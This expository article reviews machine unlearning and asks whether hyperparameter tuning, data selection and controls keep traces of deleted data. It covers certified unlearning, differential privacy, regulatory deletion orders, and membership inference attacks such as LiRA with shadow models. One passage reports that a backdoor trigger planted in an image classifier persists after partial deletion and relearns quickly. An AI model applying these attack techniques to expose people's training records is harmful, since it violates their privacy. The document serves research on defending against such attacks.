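# Whether Tuning, Selection and Compression Choices Keep Traces of Data That Unlearning Claims to Remove

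## How models are built and what unlearning promises

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the effect of particular training data from a trained model. The demand came first from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, lets people require a company to erase their personal data, and researchers often read it as also covering models trained on those data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that this reading is still debated. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has ordered a company to delete models and algorithms derived from the data of users who closed their accounts. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, take the order to suggest a duty to retrain. Safety later became a motive too, as developers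 would like a model to lose what it learned from, for example, papers on designing viruses.

Most unlearning methods change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But developers also use data to make other decisions, such as which documents to train on, how fast the model should learn and which saved copy to release. A method that edits only the weights doesn't change those decisions. Researchers disagree about whether these decisions retain traces of the deleted data, and about how much it matters if they do.

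### From raw data to release

The Allen Institute for AI published its language model Olmo 3 with the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can trace how it was built from start to finish. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe each stage in *Olmo 3*.

A tokenizer first cuts text into the units the model processes. Developers usually build one by counting which strings of characters are common in a sample of text, so its vocabulary depends on that sample. The Olmo team reused its previous model's tokenizer, which derives from OpenAI's cl100k, so part of the vocabulary depends on text that OpenAI chose.

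Data selection can remove most of the documents collected for training. One team began with 252.6 billion web documents and removed 84.6% of them using simple rules about length, symbols, spam and language. Deleting exact copies then cut the pool from 38.7 to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies cut it to 9.8 billion. The team kept only the most recently crawled page from each cluster of near-copies, so the presence of one page kept others out. It then scored the remaining documents for quality with a small classifier, trained on chat and question-answering collections as examples of good text and a sample of ordinary web pages as examples of bad. Finally, the team sorted the documents by topic and score into 480 bins and repeated the best ones up to seven times. A record used to train the classifier can therefore affect which other documents the language model trains on, even if the language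 model never trains on that record.

The team next set the mixture weights, which are the proportions of web pages, code, academic papers and other data. It trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and fitted a regression that predicts test scores from the proportions. It then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average score. That mixture leaned heavily towards science and software. When the team instead used a set of tests that stressed mathematics, coding or question answering, the search returned a different mixture. The choice of test questions therefore also affects the model, although the model isn't trained on those questions at this stage.

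Olmo 3's architecture, the layout of its network, depends less on data. The Olmo team mostly kept the previous model's design, and the main change limits how much of the preceding text three of every four layers can use, to save computation. Other developers choose an architecture by comparing candidates' scores, which makes the layout depend on data as well. Hyperparameters are settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. For one fine-tuning stage, the Olmo team ran four candidate learning rates side by side for 36 hours and compared the results. The team had developed the recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the 32-billion-parameter model, so a choice made on one model can persist in a later one.

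A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Late in the process the team had two runs that differed only in their random seed. It averaged their weights, found that the merged model did better than either run (by 2.9 and 1.6 points on mathematics), and kept it. A developer may then compress the model by pruning (deleting weights), quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits) or distillation (training a smaller model to imitate the larger one). Compression often uses data too, because developers run a few sample texts through the network to see which weights they can delete or round off.

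Developers make nearly all of these choices by comparing scores. The scores must come from data that the model did not train on, because otherwise the model that memorized the most would win. Developers usually hold back part of the data as a validation set and use it only to compare candidates. After enough comparisons, the winner's validation score overstates how well it performs on new data, so careful developers also keep a test set that they use only once. The Olmo team set aside four benchmarks in this way and did not run the model on them before release.

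When data are scarce, developers use cross-validation instead. They split the data into, say, five parts. For each candidate setting, they train five models, each on a different four of the parts, and score each model on the part left out. They keep the setting with the best average score and usually train a final model on all the data. By then every record has affected the score of every candidate, four times as training data and once as test data.

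Someone who asks for deletion may well have a record in the validation set but not the training set. For this reason, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, count validation records as part of the data and allow deletion requests for any of them.

### Exact, certified and heuristic unlearning

The forget set is the data whose influence unlearning is meant to remove, and the retained data are everything else in the training set. The simplest way to honour a removal request is to discard the model and train a new one on the retained data. Bogen and colleagues report that the literature often calls this the "gold standard". Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, which is why researchers develop unlearning methods that avoid full retraining.

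Exact unlearning uses less computation than retraining but returns the same model or, if training involves chance, a model drawn from the same distribution. Sekhari and colleagues give a simple example in which the model is an average. The mean of 2, 4 and 9 is 5. To delete the 9, a developer subtracts its share (9/3 = 3) and multiplies the result by 3/2, which gives 3, the mean of 2 and 4, with no trace of the 9. Data can't be subtracted from a neural network this way, but a developer can plan for deletion before training. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, describes a scheme called SISA, in which the developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each and combines their outputs. To delete an example, the developer then retrains only the sub-model that used it.

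Certified unlearning requires only that the result be provably close to that of retraining, in the statistical sense defined next. The proofs mostly cover models with few parameters and convex training problems, which have no false minima where training could get stuck. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, concludes that it remains poorly understood how far most unlearning methods can be certified.

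Heuristic unlearning comes with no proof of removal. Typically the developer takes some further training steps that push the model away from the forget set and stops when the outputs look right. This adds more choices to the pipeline. *ShadowBench* (2026), a test of forgetting in language models, ran each of three such methods at five learning rates for up to three passes over the data. It used the forget set to select checkpoints, accepting one only if the model no longer produced the target's name when prompted on that set and could still write coherent text.

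Sekhari and colleagues supplied the definition of certified unlearning that much later work uses. Let D be the full data, F the forget set and D∖F the retained data. A is the learning algorithm, which turns data into a model, and R is the unlearning algorithm. R receives the forget set, the current model and some stored statistics T(D), such as an average. The pair is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every permitted request F and every set W of possible models,

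Pr[R(F, A(D), T(D)) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(∅, A(D∖F), T(D∖F)) ∈ W] + δ,

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. On the left somebody trains on everything and then deletes F. On the right somebody trains on the retained data alone and then submits an empty request. If ε and δ are small, an observer who sees only the final model can hardly tell which of the two happened. At ε = 0.1 no outcome is more than about 10% likelier in one case than in the other, leaving δ aside; at ε = 1 the factor is 2.7.

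Applying R to both sides is a technical convenience that allows the original training run to be deterministic. Many papers instead compare R's output directly with A(D∖F). In that version, ε = δ = 0 is equivalent to exact unlearning (*Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems*, 2025).

### What the learning algorithm includes

The guarantee in this definition depends on what A stands for. Formally, A is any procedure that takes in a dataset and outputs a model. It could be just the final training run, with the documents, learning rate and architecture already chosen. It could also be the whole pipeline, in which case running A on D∖F means making all of those choices again without the forget set, or reselection for short. The inequality is the same in both cases, but only the second guarantee covers the forget set's influence on those choices.

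Later definitions leave the same gap. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) requires a model close to one that a "suitable retraining procedure" would produce from the retained data, but leaves open which procedures are suitable. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) requires only that some comparison algorithm exist. The proofs for actual methods are narrower than the definitions because they generally assume that A minimizes one fixed loss function whose settings are given.

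Jayraj, Sahoo and Mittla (2026) express the difference as two formulas in *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation*, where D is the raw collection, F is the set of deleted records, C is the rule that selects training data, and A is the training procedure. Reselecting the data and then training gives A(C(D∖F)), while removing the deleted records from the old training set gives A(C(D)∖F). Their example has three documents, a, b and c, in that order. Document a resembles b and b resembles c, but a does not resemble c. The rule drops any document that resembles an earlier one in the raw collection, so only a is used for training. If the owner of b asks for deletion, a service that edits the old training set would change nothing, since b was never in it. But without b, the rule would no longer drop c, so a pipeline run from the start would train on a and c. In a test on 1,001 records from the question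 site AskUbuntu, deleting an excluded record let another into the training set at 13 of the 51 similarity cutoffs tried.

The same can happen with a setting. Suppose training is deterministic and a different learning rate would have won without the forget set. If A means only the final run, a method that perfectly reproduces retraining at the old learning rate achieves ε = δ = 0. If A means the whole pipeline, that method always returns one model, while reselection would always return another. Let W contain only the first model. The left side of the inequality is then 1 and the probability on the right is 0, so the inequality holds only with δ = 1, which guarantees nothing. Enough random noise can mask the difference between the two models, but certified methods fit their noise to the much smaller shift that deletion causes at a fixed setting. In *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*,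 Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022) prove that the approximate methods of their day fail in a similar way once cross-validation has chosen the model.

### Differential privacy

The two parameters ε and δ come from differential privacy, an older guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can affect what an algorithm puts out. In the form that Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, use, a randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of outputs,

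Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

One can think of δ as roughly the chance that the protection fails. The standard way to meet the condition for neural networks is to limit the influence of each training example at every step and add random noise.

An unlearning algorithm is given the records to remove, whereas differential privacy has to protect everyone in advance, which reduces accuracy more. Sekhari and colleagues compare the two for convex problems with n records and a model with d parameters. They show that methods based on differential privacy can handle about n/√d deletions before accuracy on new data suffers, while their own method, which uses the deleted records, can handle about n/d^(1/4). With 10,000 parameters, and ignoring constants, that is 1% of the records compared with 10%.

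Training a model with differential privacy from the start limits how much any single record can contribute to it. But the noise added in a training run covers only that run, and a developer who tried fifty settings and kept the best has used the data fifty times. Private selection is designed to cover this by making the choice among candidates satisfy differential privacy too.

### Membership inference

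Most unlearning methods for deep learning have no proof that they work, so researchers test them with attacks. One such attack, membership inference, tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) did this with shadow models, which the attacker trains on similar data to imitate the target model. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, and learns to recognise membership by comparing the model's responses to those records with its responses to others.

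A stronger version, the Likelihood-Ratio Attack or LiRA, does this one record at a time. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) describes the steps. The attacker trains up to 256 shadow models, some with the record and some without it. The attacker notes the probability p that each shadow model gives the record's correct label and converts it to log(p/(1−p)), which spreads out values near 1 (0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6). The scores form two bell curves, one for "in" and one for "out". The attacker then queries the real model and calculates which curve makes its score more likely, and by what factor.

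Average accuracy is a poor measure of membership inference attacks. A lecture at Northeastern University compares two attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first endangers anyone. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. For example, an attack with a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 non-members. If it flags 150 of 1,000 members at the same threshold, its true positive rate is 15%, compared with 1% for random guessing.

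Even an attack with a high rate can be wrong about most of the people it flags. If the same attack is run on 10,000 people, 100 of whom are members, it flags 15 members and 99 non-members. Jebreel and Sánchez find that LiRA's precision often drops sharply under realistic conditions like these, and that repeated runs flag quite different people at the strictest thresholds. A failed attack is also weak evidence that no trace remains, because a better attack may later succeed.

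An attack's success also depends on which models the attacker has. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used exact unlearning to delete records from small linear models, then attacked the models. The attack did no better than chance with only the new model, but with both the old and new models it could rank deleted records above others 95% of the time for a batch of 250 deletions, and almost always for a single deletion. Exact unlearning makes the new model what it would have been without the data, but it doesn't hide that someone requested a deletion.

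### Evidence, content and capability

A trace is any difference in a released model or a pipeline choice that exists because the forget set was once used. Traces vary in what someone could do with them.

Some traces are only evidence that a record was used in training, but even that can be harmful. Shokri and colleagues attacked a model trained on Texas hospital discharge records and could tell which records were in its training data with over 70% accuracy. The attack does not directly reveal a diagnosis, but it can reveal that a person was a patient.

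Other traces let someone recover part of the record itself. Jayraj and colleagues construct a simple example with ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. They arrange the training data so that only one record has a nonzero label and that record overlaps with no other. The fitted coefficients then equal that record's features divided by a constant, so anyone who has the model can read off the sign of every private feature.

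A capability is something the model can do because of what it learned, and it may not trace back to any one record. Bogen and colleagues stress that removal works on discrete pieces of data. A developer can remove a particular paper, but not the general idea of how to synthesize a toxic molecule, which a model may assemble from many sources. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show a similar problem with a backdoor, in which poisoned training images teach an image classifier to give the wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. They assumed that the developer had identified only a tenth of the poisoned images. Retraining without those images deletes the forget set perfectly, but the trigger still worked 76–100% of the time because the other nine tenths had taught it just as well. Editing one layer of the network lowered the rate to 1.5–7.8%, but the trigger worked again within one to ten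 steps of further training, while a clean model given the same training stayed near zero. This difference shows up in relearning cost, the amount of further training a model needs to regain an ability, but not in the edited model's outputs.

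## The case that unlearning must reach every choice the deleted data shaped

Some researchers argue that a deletion request should cover every decision the data influenced, including decisions that don't show up in the weights. Suriyakumar and Wilson reach this view by asking what it means to delete someone's data. Most developers use every record twice, both to minimize an objective and to tune its settings, often by cross-validation. Papernot and Steinke had already shown, with a support vector machine, that a tuned setting can reveal whether a record was in the data. Suriyakumar and Wilson then proved that certified unlearning can leave such a trace.

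### How cross-validation breaks the certificate

Their theorem concerns models that minimize an average loss plus λ times a penalty on large parameters. The developer has to choose λ, a hyperparameter called the regularization strength. There is no penalty at λ = 0, and increasing λ pulls the parameters towards zero.

Their method deletes a record without retraining. It uses the curvature of the loss around the current model to estimate where the minimum would lie without that record, then moves the model there in one step. For m deletions among n records, the result is within a distance of order m²/n² of the model that retraining at the same λ would produce, and the method adds random noise of about that size to mask the difference. Deleting one record can shift the retrained model by order 1/n, but the step reproduces that shift to within order 1/n², so the noise only has to mask the remaining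 error. If the unlearned model is off by order 1/n for some other reason, the noise won't hide it.

Proposition 1 in the paper gives such a reason. The model is a single number θ, its loss on a record z is ½(z − θ)², and the developer sets the penalty strength λ to either 0 or ∞. The best θ is the mean of the data when λ = 0, and it is 0 whatever the data when λ = ∞. Of the n records, n − 1 have the value −1/n and one has the value n. The developer chooses λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one record at a time.

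In an example with n = 10, nine records are −0.1 and one is 10. If the developer leaves out the large record, the mean of the others is −0.1, which misses it by 10.1, while zero misses it by 10. If the developer leaves out a small record, the mean of the others is 1.02, which misses it by 1.12, while zero misses it by 0.1. Zero is closer in both cases, and its average loss is 5.00, compared with 5.67 for the mean, so the developer picks λ = ∞ and releases θ = 0.

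Now the owner of the large record asks for deletion. At λ = ∞ the model is 0 with or without that record, so unlearning changes nothing. But the remaining data are nine copies of −0.1, which their mean predicts perfectly, so a developer who chose λ again would pick λ = 0 and release −0.1. For general n, the unlearned model is 0 and the reselected model is −1/n.

The gap is exactly 1/n. (The paper prints o(1/n), which would shrink faster than 1/n, but this is probably a slip, as the construction gives 1/n and the argument depends on a gap of that size.) Noise of order 1/n² is too small to hide the gap, and the gap grows relative to the noise as n increases. With 1,000 records and noise of 10/n², for example, the two models are 100 standard deviations apart, and no useful ε and δ can hold. The original theorem is still correct, because it only guarantees closeness to retraining at the same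 λ.

### A bounded example

One can object that the record at n violates the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires the loss to be L-Lipschitz, meaning moving θ by one unit changes the loss on any record by at most L. At θ = 0 the loss on a record at n has slope n, so L must be at least n. The prescribed noise grows at least in proportion to L, which makes it of order 1/n here, as wide as the gap. A developer who followed the method exactly might therefore have added enough noise.

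The objection is right about this dataset, but the problem can arise without an outlier, as in the following example, which is not from the paper. Suppose 200 people answer a yes-or-no question, 110 with yes and 90 with no, and the developer records yes as +1 and no as −1. The loss and the two choices of λ are the same as before. As long as θ stays between −1 and 1, the slope never exceeds 2 however many people answer, so the Lipschitz condition holds with L = 2. Then one person who said yes asks for their answer to be deleted.

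| | Leave-one-out loss of the mean | Leave-one-out loss of zero | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion (110 yes, 90 no) | 0.49999 | 0.5 | mean, 0.1 |
| After deletion, choosing again (109 yes, 90 no) | 0.50046 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After deletion, keeping the old choice | not computed | not computed | mean, 0.0955 |

The choice flips because leaving a record out pulls the mean slightly away from it, which slightly raises the mean's error in every comparison. The mean is therefore chosen only if the square of the sum of the records exceeds 2n − 1, where n is the number of records. Before the deletion, the sum is 20, and its square, 400, is just above the threshold of 399. After the deletion, the sum is 19, and its square, 361, is below the new threshold of 397.

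The gap between the unlearned and the reselected model is 0.0955, about 19 times 1/n, which is much larger relative to n than in the original proof. With 10,100 yeses and 9,900 noes, one deletion flips the choice in the same way, and the gap is still about 0.01. Exact unlearning by retraining at λ = 0 on the remaining 199 records also leaves a gap of 0.0955.

This trace reveals the deleted person's answer. Suppose an observer knows how the developer tunes and that one person has withdrawn, leaving 199 answers. From 0.0955 the observer can work out that 109 of the remaining people said yes. The possible means are 0.01 apart, so noise of order 1/n² = 0.000025 hardly affects this inference. Cross-validation on those 199 answers would have picked zero, so the developer must have made the choice with the deleted record included. Only a yes would have led cross-validation to pick the mean, so the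 deleted person must have said yes.

The example relies on a near-tie because the developer had only two options. With 150 yeses and 50 noes, the mean wins easily and no single deletion changes the choice. If the developer can instead pick any λ, the failure doesn't require a near-tie. Cross-validation then shrinks the mean by a factor of 0.50 before the deletion and 0.45 after it. Unlearning with the old factor gives 0.0479 and reselection gives 0.0429, so the gap is again about 1/n, or 200 times 1/n². On the data with 150 yeses, the same calculation gives a gap of only 0.00014, which noise of order 1/n² could plausibly hide. The failure is serious when the mean is not much larger than its statistical error, because the best penalty then depends noticeably on single records.

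Suriyakumar and Wilson think it likely that all unlearning methods, including exact ones, leak information through other stages such as exploratory data analysis and feature selection, and they call for definitions of deletion that cover the whole pipeline. Their proof covers only one setting of one simple model, but the mechanism is general. It requires only a choice based on a score and a record that can change the score enough to change the choice, and developers also choose checkpoints and data mixtures by score. Experiments are needed to measure how often a single record changes a choice in practice.

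The obvious remedy is to repeat the selection after every deletion, but this gives up the speed that makes unlearning attractive. Leave-one-out selection among k settings on n examples takes n × k fits. In a test on telling handwritten 3s from 8s, one unlearning method ran about 2,600 times faster than a single retraining. Researchers already use the same curvature estimate as this method to approximate leave-one-out scores, so a developer might repeat the selection with little computation. Some pipelines also allow exact deletion with reselection.

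### Controls that inherit the recipe

An evaluation could detect an inherited choice by comparing the unlearned model with a control for which the developer made the choice again without the deleted data. Recent evaluations often use a control that keeps the original choice. In the example of the 200 answers, such a control keeps λ = 0, trains on the remaining 199 records and returns 0.0955. The unlearned model matches it and gets a perfect score, although the developer would have released 0 if the deleted person had never answered.

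*PeriUn* (Yoo, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests unlearning on image classifiers by deleting 3,000 training images at a time. Its tables list the same training settings for the original model and the retrained control. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, both train for 30 passes over the data with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it plays the same role as λ in the proof above. The main score is the product of three measures of how closely the unlearned model's accuracy matches the control's, on the deleted, retained and test images. The paper's method scores 97.9 out of 100, which is good evidence that it imitates retraining at a weight decay of 0.0005. The experiment doesn't test whether that value would have been chosen without the 3,000 images.

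The same tables contain a more literal trace of the deleted data. Before training, the developer subtracts an average brightness from each colour channel of every image. Both models use 0.4914, 0.4822 and 0.4465, the averages for the full CIFAR-10 training set. The control never trains on the deleted images, but it still uses numbers computed partly from them. The effect must be tiny, since only 3,000 of the 50,000 images were deleted, but it shows how easily a "clean" control can keep a trace of deleted data without anyone intending it.

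Other papers from 2026 match the two models just as closely. *AI Engram* (2026) gives the original and the retrained model corresponding random seeds. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) injects facts into small and mid-sized open language models, and its control "replays the identical stream" of training data minus the facts to forget. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" too loosely, recommends matching. Its ideal reference model trains on the retained data "with matched hyperparameters".

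Matching the control's settings to the original's isolates the effect of the data on the weights. If the two models also differed in learning rate, nobody could tell whether the data or the learning rate caused a difference in behaviour. Matching is therefore the right experiment for comparing two unlearning methods, but it doesn't answer the question that Suriyakumar and Wilson ask. Answering that would take a second control that repeats the search for settings on the retained data, with one training run per candidate setting.

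Researchers in related work already treat tuned settings as carrying information. In *Learning with Unlearning*, Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026) study models that learn a series of tasks and must also delete data on request. For the learning part, they choose settings on half of the classes and use them on the other half without further tuning, because tuning on data from future tasks would give the method an unfair advantage. The same reasoning seems to apply to a control that uses settings tuned on deleted data.

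A stronger attack doesn't solve the problem, because it still measures distance from the control. Vahedifar and colleagues test the deleted images with a version of LiRA, using 16 shadow models and taking the retrained model as their example of a model that never saw the image. The attack is far more sensitive than comparing accuracies. In one test on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, one unlearned model's accuracy on the deleted images was within about five points of the control's, yet the attack scored 89 against it, where 50 is chance. Another model's accuracy was 26 points away from the control's, but the attack scored only 55. If the control inherits a setting that the deleted data shaped, however, the attack will not flag that setting.

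The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that evaluations of large language models often have no copy retrained without the deleted data to compare against, so they rely on proxy measures and benchmark datasets. A developer who can't afford to retrain once can't afford to repeat the tuning either, so nobody has directly measured what inherited choices contribute on the largest models.

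### Orders to delete derived models

In some cases, the law already requires a company to delete what it built with the data as well as the data itself. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, to delete its models. According to the JOLT Digest, a legal news site at Harvard, the company used customers' photos to develop face recognition software, which it sold to businesses under the name Ever AI and later Paravision. In January 2021 the FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The commissioners later voted 4–0 to finalize a settlement.

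According to the FTC's analysis of the order, the settlement requires Everalbum to delete photos and videos of users who asked to deactivate their accounts, face recognition data that the company created without express consent, and the models and algorithms it developed with users' photos. *FTC Consent Order Provides Insight on Conspicuous Disclosure*, a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, gives a 90-day deadline for each.

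The FTC order covers "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from users of the app. That includes users who had kept their accounts, although papers on unlearning sometimes describe the order as limited to people who had closed theirs. The phrase "in part" sets no minimum. Suppose Everalbum had trained a model on other photos but picked its learning rate by comparing scores on Ever photos. The company would arguably have developed that model in part using the Ever photos, and would have to destroy it. On this reading, the order reaches tuning through the tuned model.

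But the definition doesn't mention hyperparameters, architectures or training recipes. Suppose the company wrote down the winning learning rate, deleted the model, and trained a new one at that rate on photos it had permission to use. The wording would support a regulator who said that a recipe is a kind of algorithm, or that the old photos still influenced the new model. It would also support the company if it answered that a learning rate is just a number.

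The reasons for the order differ from the privacy argument. *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021), from the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, notes that earlier FTC orders had let companies keep their algorithms even when they had to delete the data. It compares the new approach to the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine, under which American courts exclude evidence that police found through an illegal search. Rebecca Slaughter, then the agency's acting chair, compared it to making a company hand over money it earned by deception. Commissioner Rohit Chopra, quoted by LexBlog, wanted to deprive wrongdoers of technology they had built from unlawfully collected data.

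None of these reasons depends on whether anyone could learn something about a user from the model. If the photos helped the company choose a good learning rate, the company benefited from them even if that rate reveals nothing about anybody. An argument from ill-gotten gains can therefore cover choices that an argument from privacy would not. But unlike the privacy argument, the ill-gotten gains argument does not apply when someone gave valid consent and later withdraws it, because the company did nothing wrong when it tuned on that person's data.

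The FTC has used similar terms since. In 2022, it required the weight-loss company WW International to destroy algorithms derived from children's data. In 2023, after a case about face recognition in Rite Aid's shops, it required the pharmacy chain to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' images. Like the Everalbum order, these orders refer to models and algorithms and don't specifically mention settings.

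European regulators have focused on whether a model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data from the model, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. It also said that regulators may order a company to erase a model it developed unlawfully. The Hamburg data protection authority had argued earlier in 2024 that large language models store no personal data, so a person's right to erasure applies to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. Neither text lists hyperparameters among the things to erase. Under the Board's test, a tuned setting would presumably matter only if it helped somebody learn about a person whose data went into it, as the choice between the mean and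 zero does in the example of the 200 answers.

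## The case that differential privacy can bound what tuning reveals

If a tuned setting matters only when it helps somebody learn about a person, a developer needs to know how much it could help. Differential privacy sets an upper limit, ε, which can apply to a published learning rate as well as to a model. Researchers who take this approach agree that tuning leaks information, but they argue that a developer can keep the leak below a known limit, and that this limit needn't grow much with the number of settings tried.

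Such a limit can also cover deletion requests. If a developer runs the whole pipeline, including tuning, with ε = 1 and δ = 0, no output is more than 2.7 times as likely with a given person's record as without it. If that person later asks for deletion, the developer can leave the model as it is, because its distribution is already within that factor of what reselection and retraining without the record would produce. The guarantee weakens as the forget set grows.

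### A penalty weight that gives away eight records

The support vector machine that Papernot and Steinke used to demonstrate the leak sorts points in a plane into two classes by drawing a line between them. It looks for a line with a wide empty margin on both sides, but it tolerates some points inside the margin or on the wrong side. For each training point it adds up

‖w‖² + α · max{0, 1 − y(w·x + b)},

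where x is the point, y is its class (+1 or −1), and w and b fix the line. The first part is small when the margin is wide. The second part is a penalty for points that violate the margin, and the hyperparameter α is the weight of that penalty.

Papernot and Steinke drew 40 points from two round clouds whose centres lie about six standard deviations apart. They measured accuracy over a range of values for α and found that raising α only lowered it. Then they added eight outliers to the negative class, all at the same spot, 1.9 standard deviations from the centre of the positive cloud and 4.6 from the centre of the negative cloud. With these outliers, accuracy peaked at around α = 8.

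An observer who knows the other 40 points and the tuning procedure can conclude from a published value of 8 that the eight outliers were in the data. This is membership inference from a single number, without access to the model. The observer must already suspect those eight points, because the published value does not describe them.

Papernot and Steinke present this as a constructed case. They chose where to place the outliers, which make up a sixth of the enlarged dataset. They also measured accuracy on the training points, whereas a careful developer would hold some data back. The example is therefore weak evidence of how often tuning reveals anyone's data in practice. It does show a gap in a common procedure. A developer tunes without privacy protection, then uses the chosen setting for one final, private training run, and the ε for that run doesn't cover the choice of α.

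### Why the best of twenty runs can cost twenty times as much

A developer might try to close the gap by making every tuning run differentially private. If each run satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε, the basic composition rule says that m runs on the same data together satisfy it with parameter mε. Publishing only the best run doesn't, in general, lower this combined parameter.

Papernot and Steinke prove that publishing the best of several training runs can reveal far more than publishing a single run. In their example, each run turns out either good or bad. At ε = 1, a run turns out bad with probability 73% if a certain person's record is in the data and 27% if it isn't. The ratio is about 2.7, or e, the most that ε = 1 allows. If the developer does 20 runs and publishes the best, the published result is bad only if all 20 were bad, which has a probability of 0.19% with the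 record and about four in a trillion without it. The ratio is then about 485 million, or e²⁰, so anyone who sees a bad result can be practically certain that the record was in the data.

This happens only about once in 500 searches. A developer who accepts a small failure probability δ can also use a sharper composition rule, under which the privacy loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs. Even for a modest search of 20 runs, though, that square root is more than four. To keep the total at ε = 1 under the basic rule, the developer would have to give each run an ε of 0.05, which for simple noise-adding methods means 20 times as much noise.

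### Drawing the number of runs at random

Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, found that the cost almost disappears if nobody outside knows how many runs the developer did. The procedure is short:

1. The developer lists the m candidate settings in advance.
2. The developer draws the number of runs, K, from a fixed probability distribution and keeps it secret.
3. For each of the K runs, the developer picks one of the m settings at random, trains with it privately and scores the result.
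4. The developer releases the best of the K results and nothing else.

In Liu and Talwar's version, the developer stops after each run with probability γ, so K follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/γ. With γ = 0.05, the mean is 20. In the example with good and bad runs, a bad final result no longer requires 20 bad runs in a row, because the search may have stopped early. The probability of a bad final result is 12.0% with the record and 1.8% without it, which reduces the ratio from 485 million to 6.6.

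Their proof that the total cost never exceeds 3ε takes only a few lines. Consider one particular result. Let p be the probability that a single run produces it, p₀ the probability that a single run produces something better, and p₁ = p + p₀. Summing over all possible values of K, the probability that the whole search releases this result is

γp / [(γ + (1 − γ)p₀) · (γ + (1 − γ)p₁)].

Because each run is private, adding or removing one record changes p, p₀ and p₁ by a factor of at most e^ε each. The formula contains each of them once, so its value changes by a factor of at most e^(3ε). This bound does not depend on the stopping probability γ, so it is the same for a search that averages 1,000 runs as for one that averages 20.

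A developer who knows in advance what score is good enough can do better by repeating the random runs until one reaches that threshold and releasing that one, for a total privacy loss of 2ε. But if the threshold is too high, the search may never end. Liu and Talwar show that starting high and lowering the threshold along the way doesn't solve this problem, because with R different thresholds the privacy loss can grow R-fold.

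They also prove that a factor of about two is unavoidable for any method that works with arbitrary private candidates. The proof compares one dataset on which all m candidates do equally well with m other datasets, on each of which a different candidate is clearly the best. On the first dataset, some candidate must have at most a 1/m chance of being selected. A useful method has to select that candidate with reasonable probability on the dataset where it is clearly the best, so its chance of selection must rise by a factor of nearly m. But its chance of a good score only has to rise by a factor of about √m. Since m is the square of √m, the selection must be about twice as sensitive to each changed record as the candidates are, so its ε must be about twice as large.

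### The general bound

Papernot and Steinke closed most of the distance between 3 and 2 by changing the distribution of K. They also extended the result to the kind of guarantee that neural network training can offer. Such training usually adds Gaussian noise, which does not satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0, and researchers keep track of it with a variant called Rényi differential privacy. For two datasets that differ in one record, let P and P′ be the two distributions of the output. The Rényi divergence of order λ > 1 is

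D_λ(P‖P′) = 1/(λ − 1) · log E[(P(Y)/P′(Y))^(λ−1)],

where Y is an output drawn from P and E denotes the average over such draws. An algorithm is (λ, ε)-Rényi private if this never exceeds ε. A higher order λ gives more weight to outputs that are much likelier under one dataset than under the other, and as λ goes to infinity only the worst output counts, which is ordinary differential privacy with δ = 0.

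Let Q be one step of the search, in which the developer picks a random setting and trains with it. Suppose Q is Rényi private at two orders, with limit ε at order λ and limit ε̂ at order λ̂. The developer draws K from a truncated negative binomial distribution, which has a shape parameter η > −1 and a second parameter γ between 0 and 1. For η = 1 this is the geometric distribution from before. For η = 0 it is the logarithmic distribution, in which K = k has probability (1 − γ)^k / (k · log(1/γ)). Papernot and Steinke's Theorem 2 states that the best of the K runs is then (λ, ε′)-Rényi private with

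ε′ = ε + (1 + η)(1 − 1/λ̂)ε̂ + (1 + η) · log(1/γ)/λ̂ + log E[K]/(λ − 1),

where E[K] is the mean number of runs and the logarithms are natural. The first term is the cost of the winning run on its own. The other three are the price of having selected it from among others, and the mean number of runs appears only inside a logarithm.

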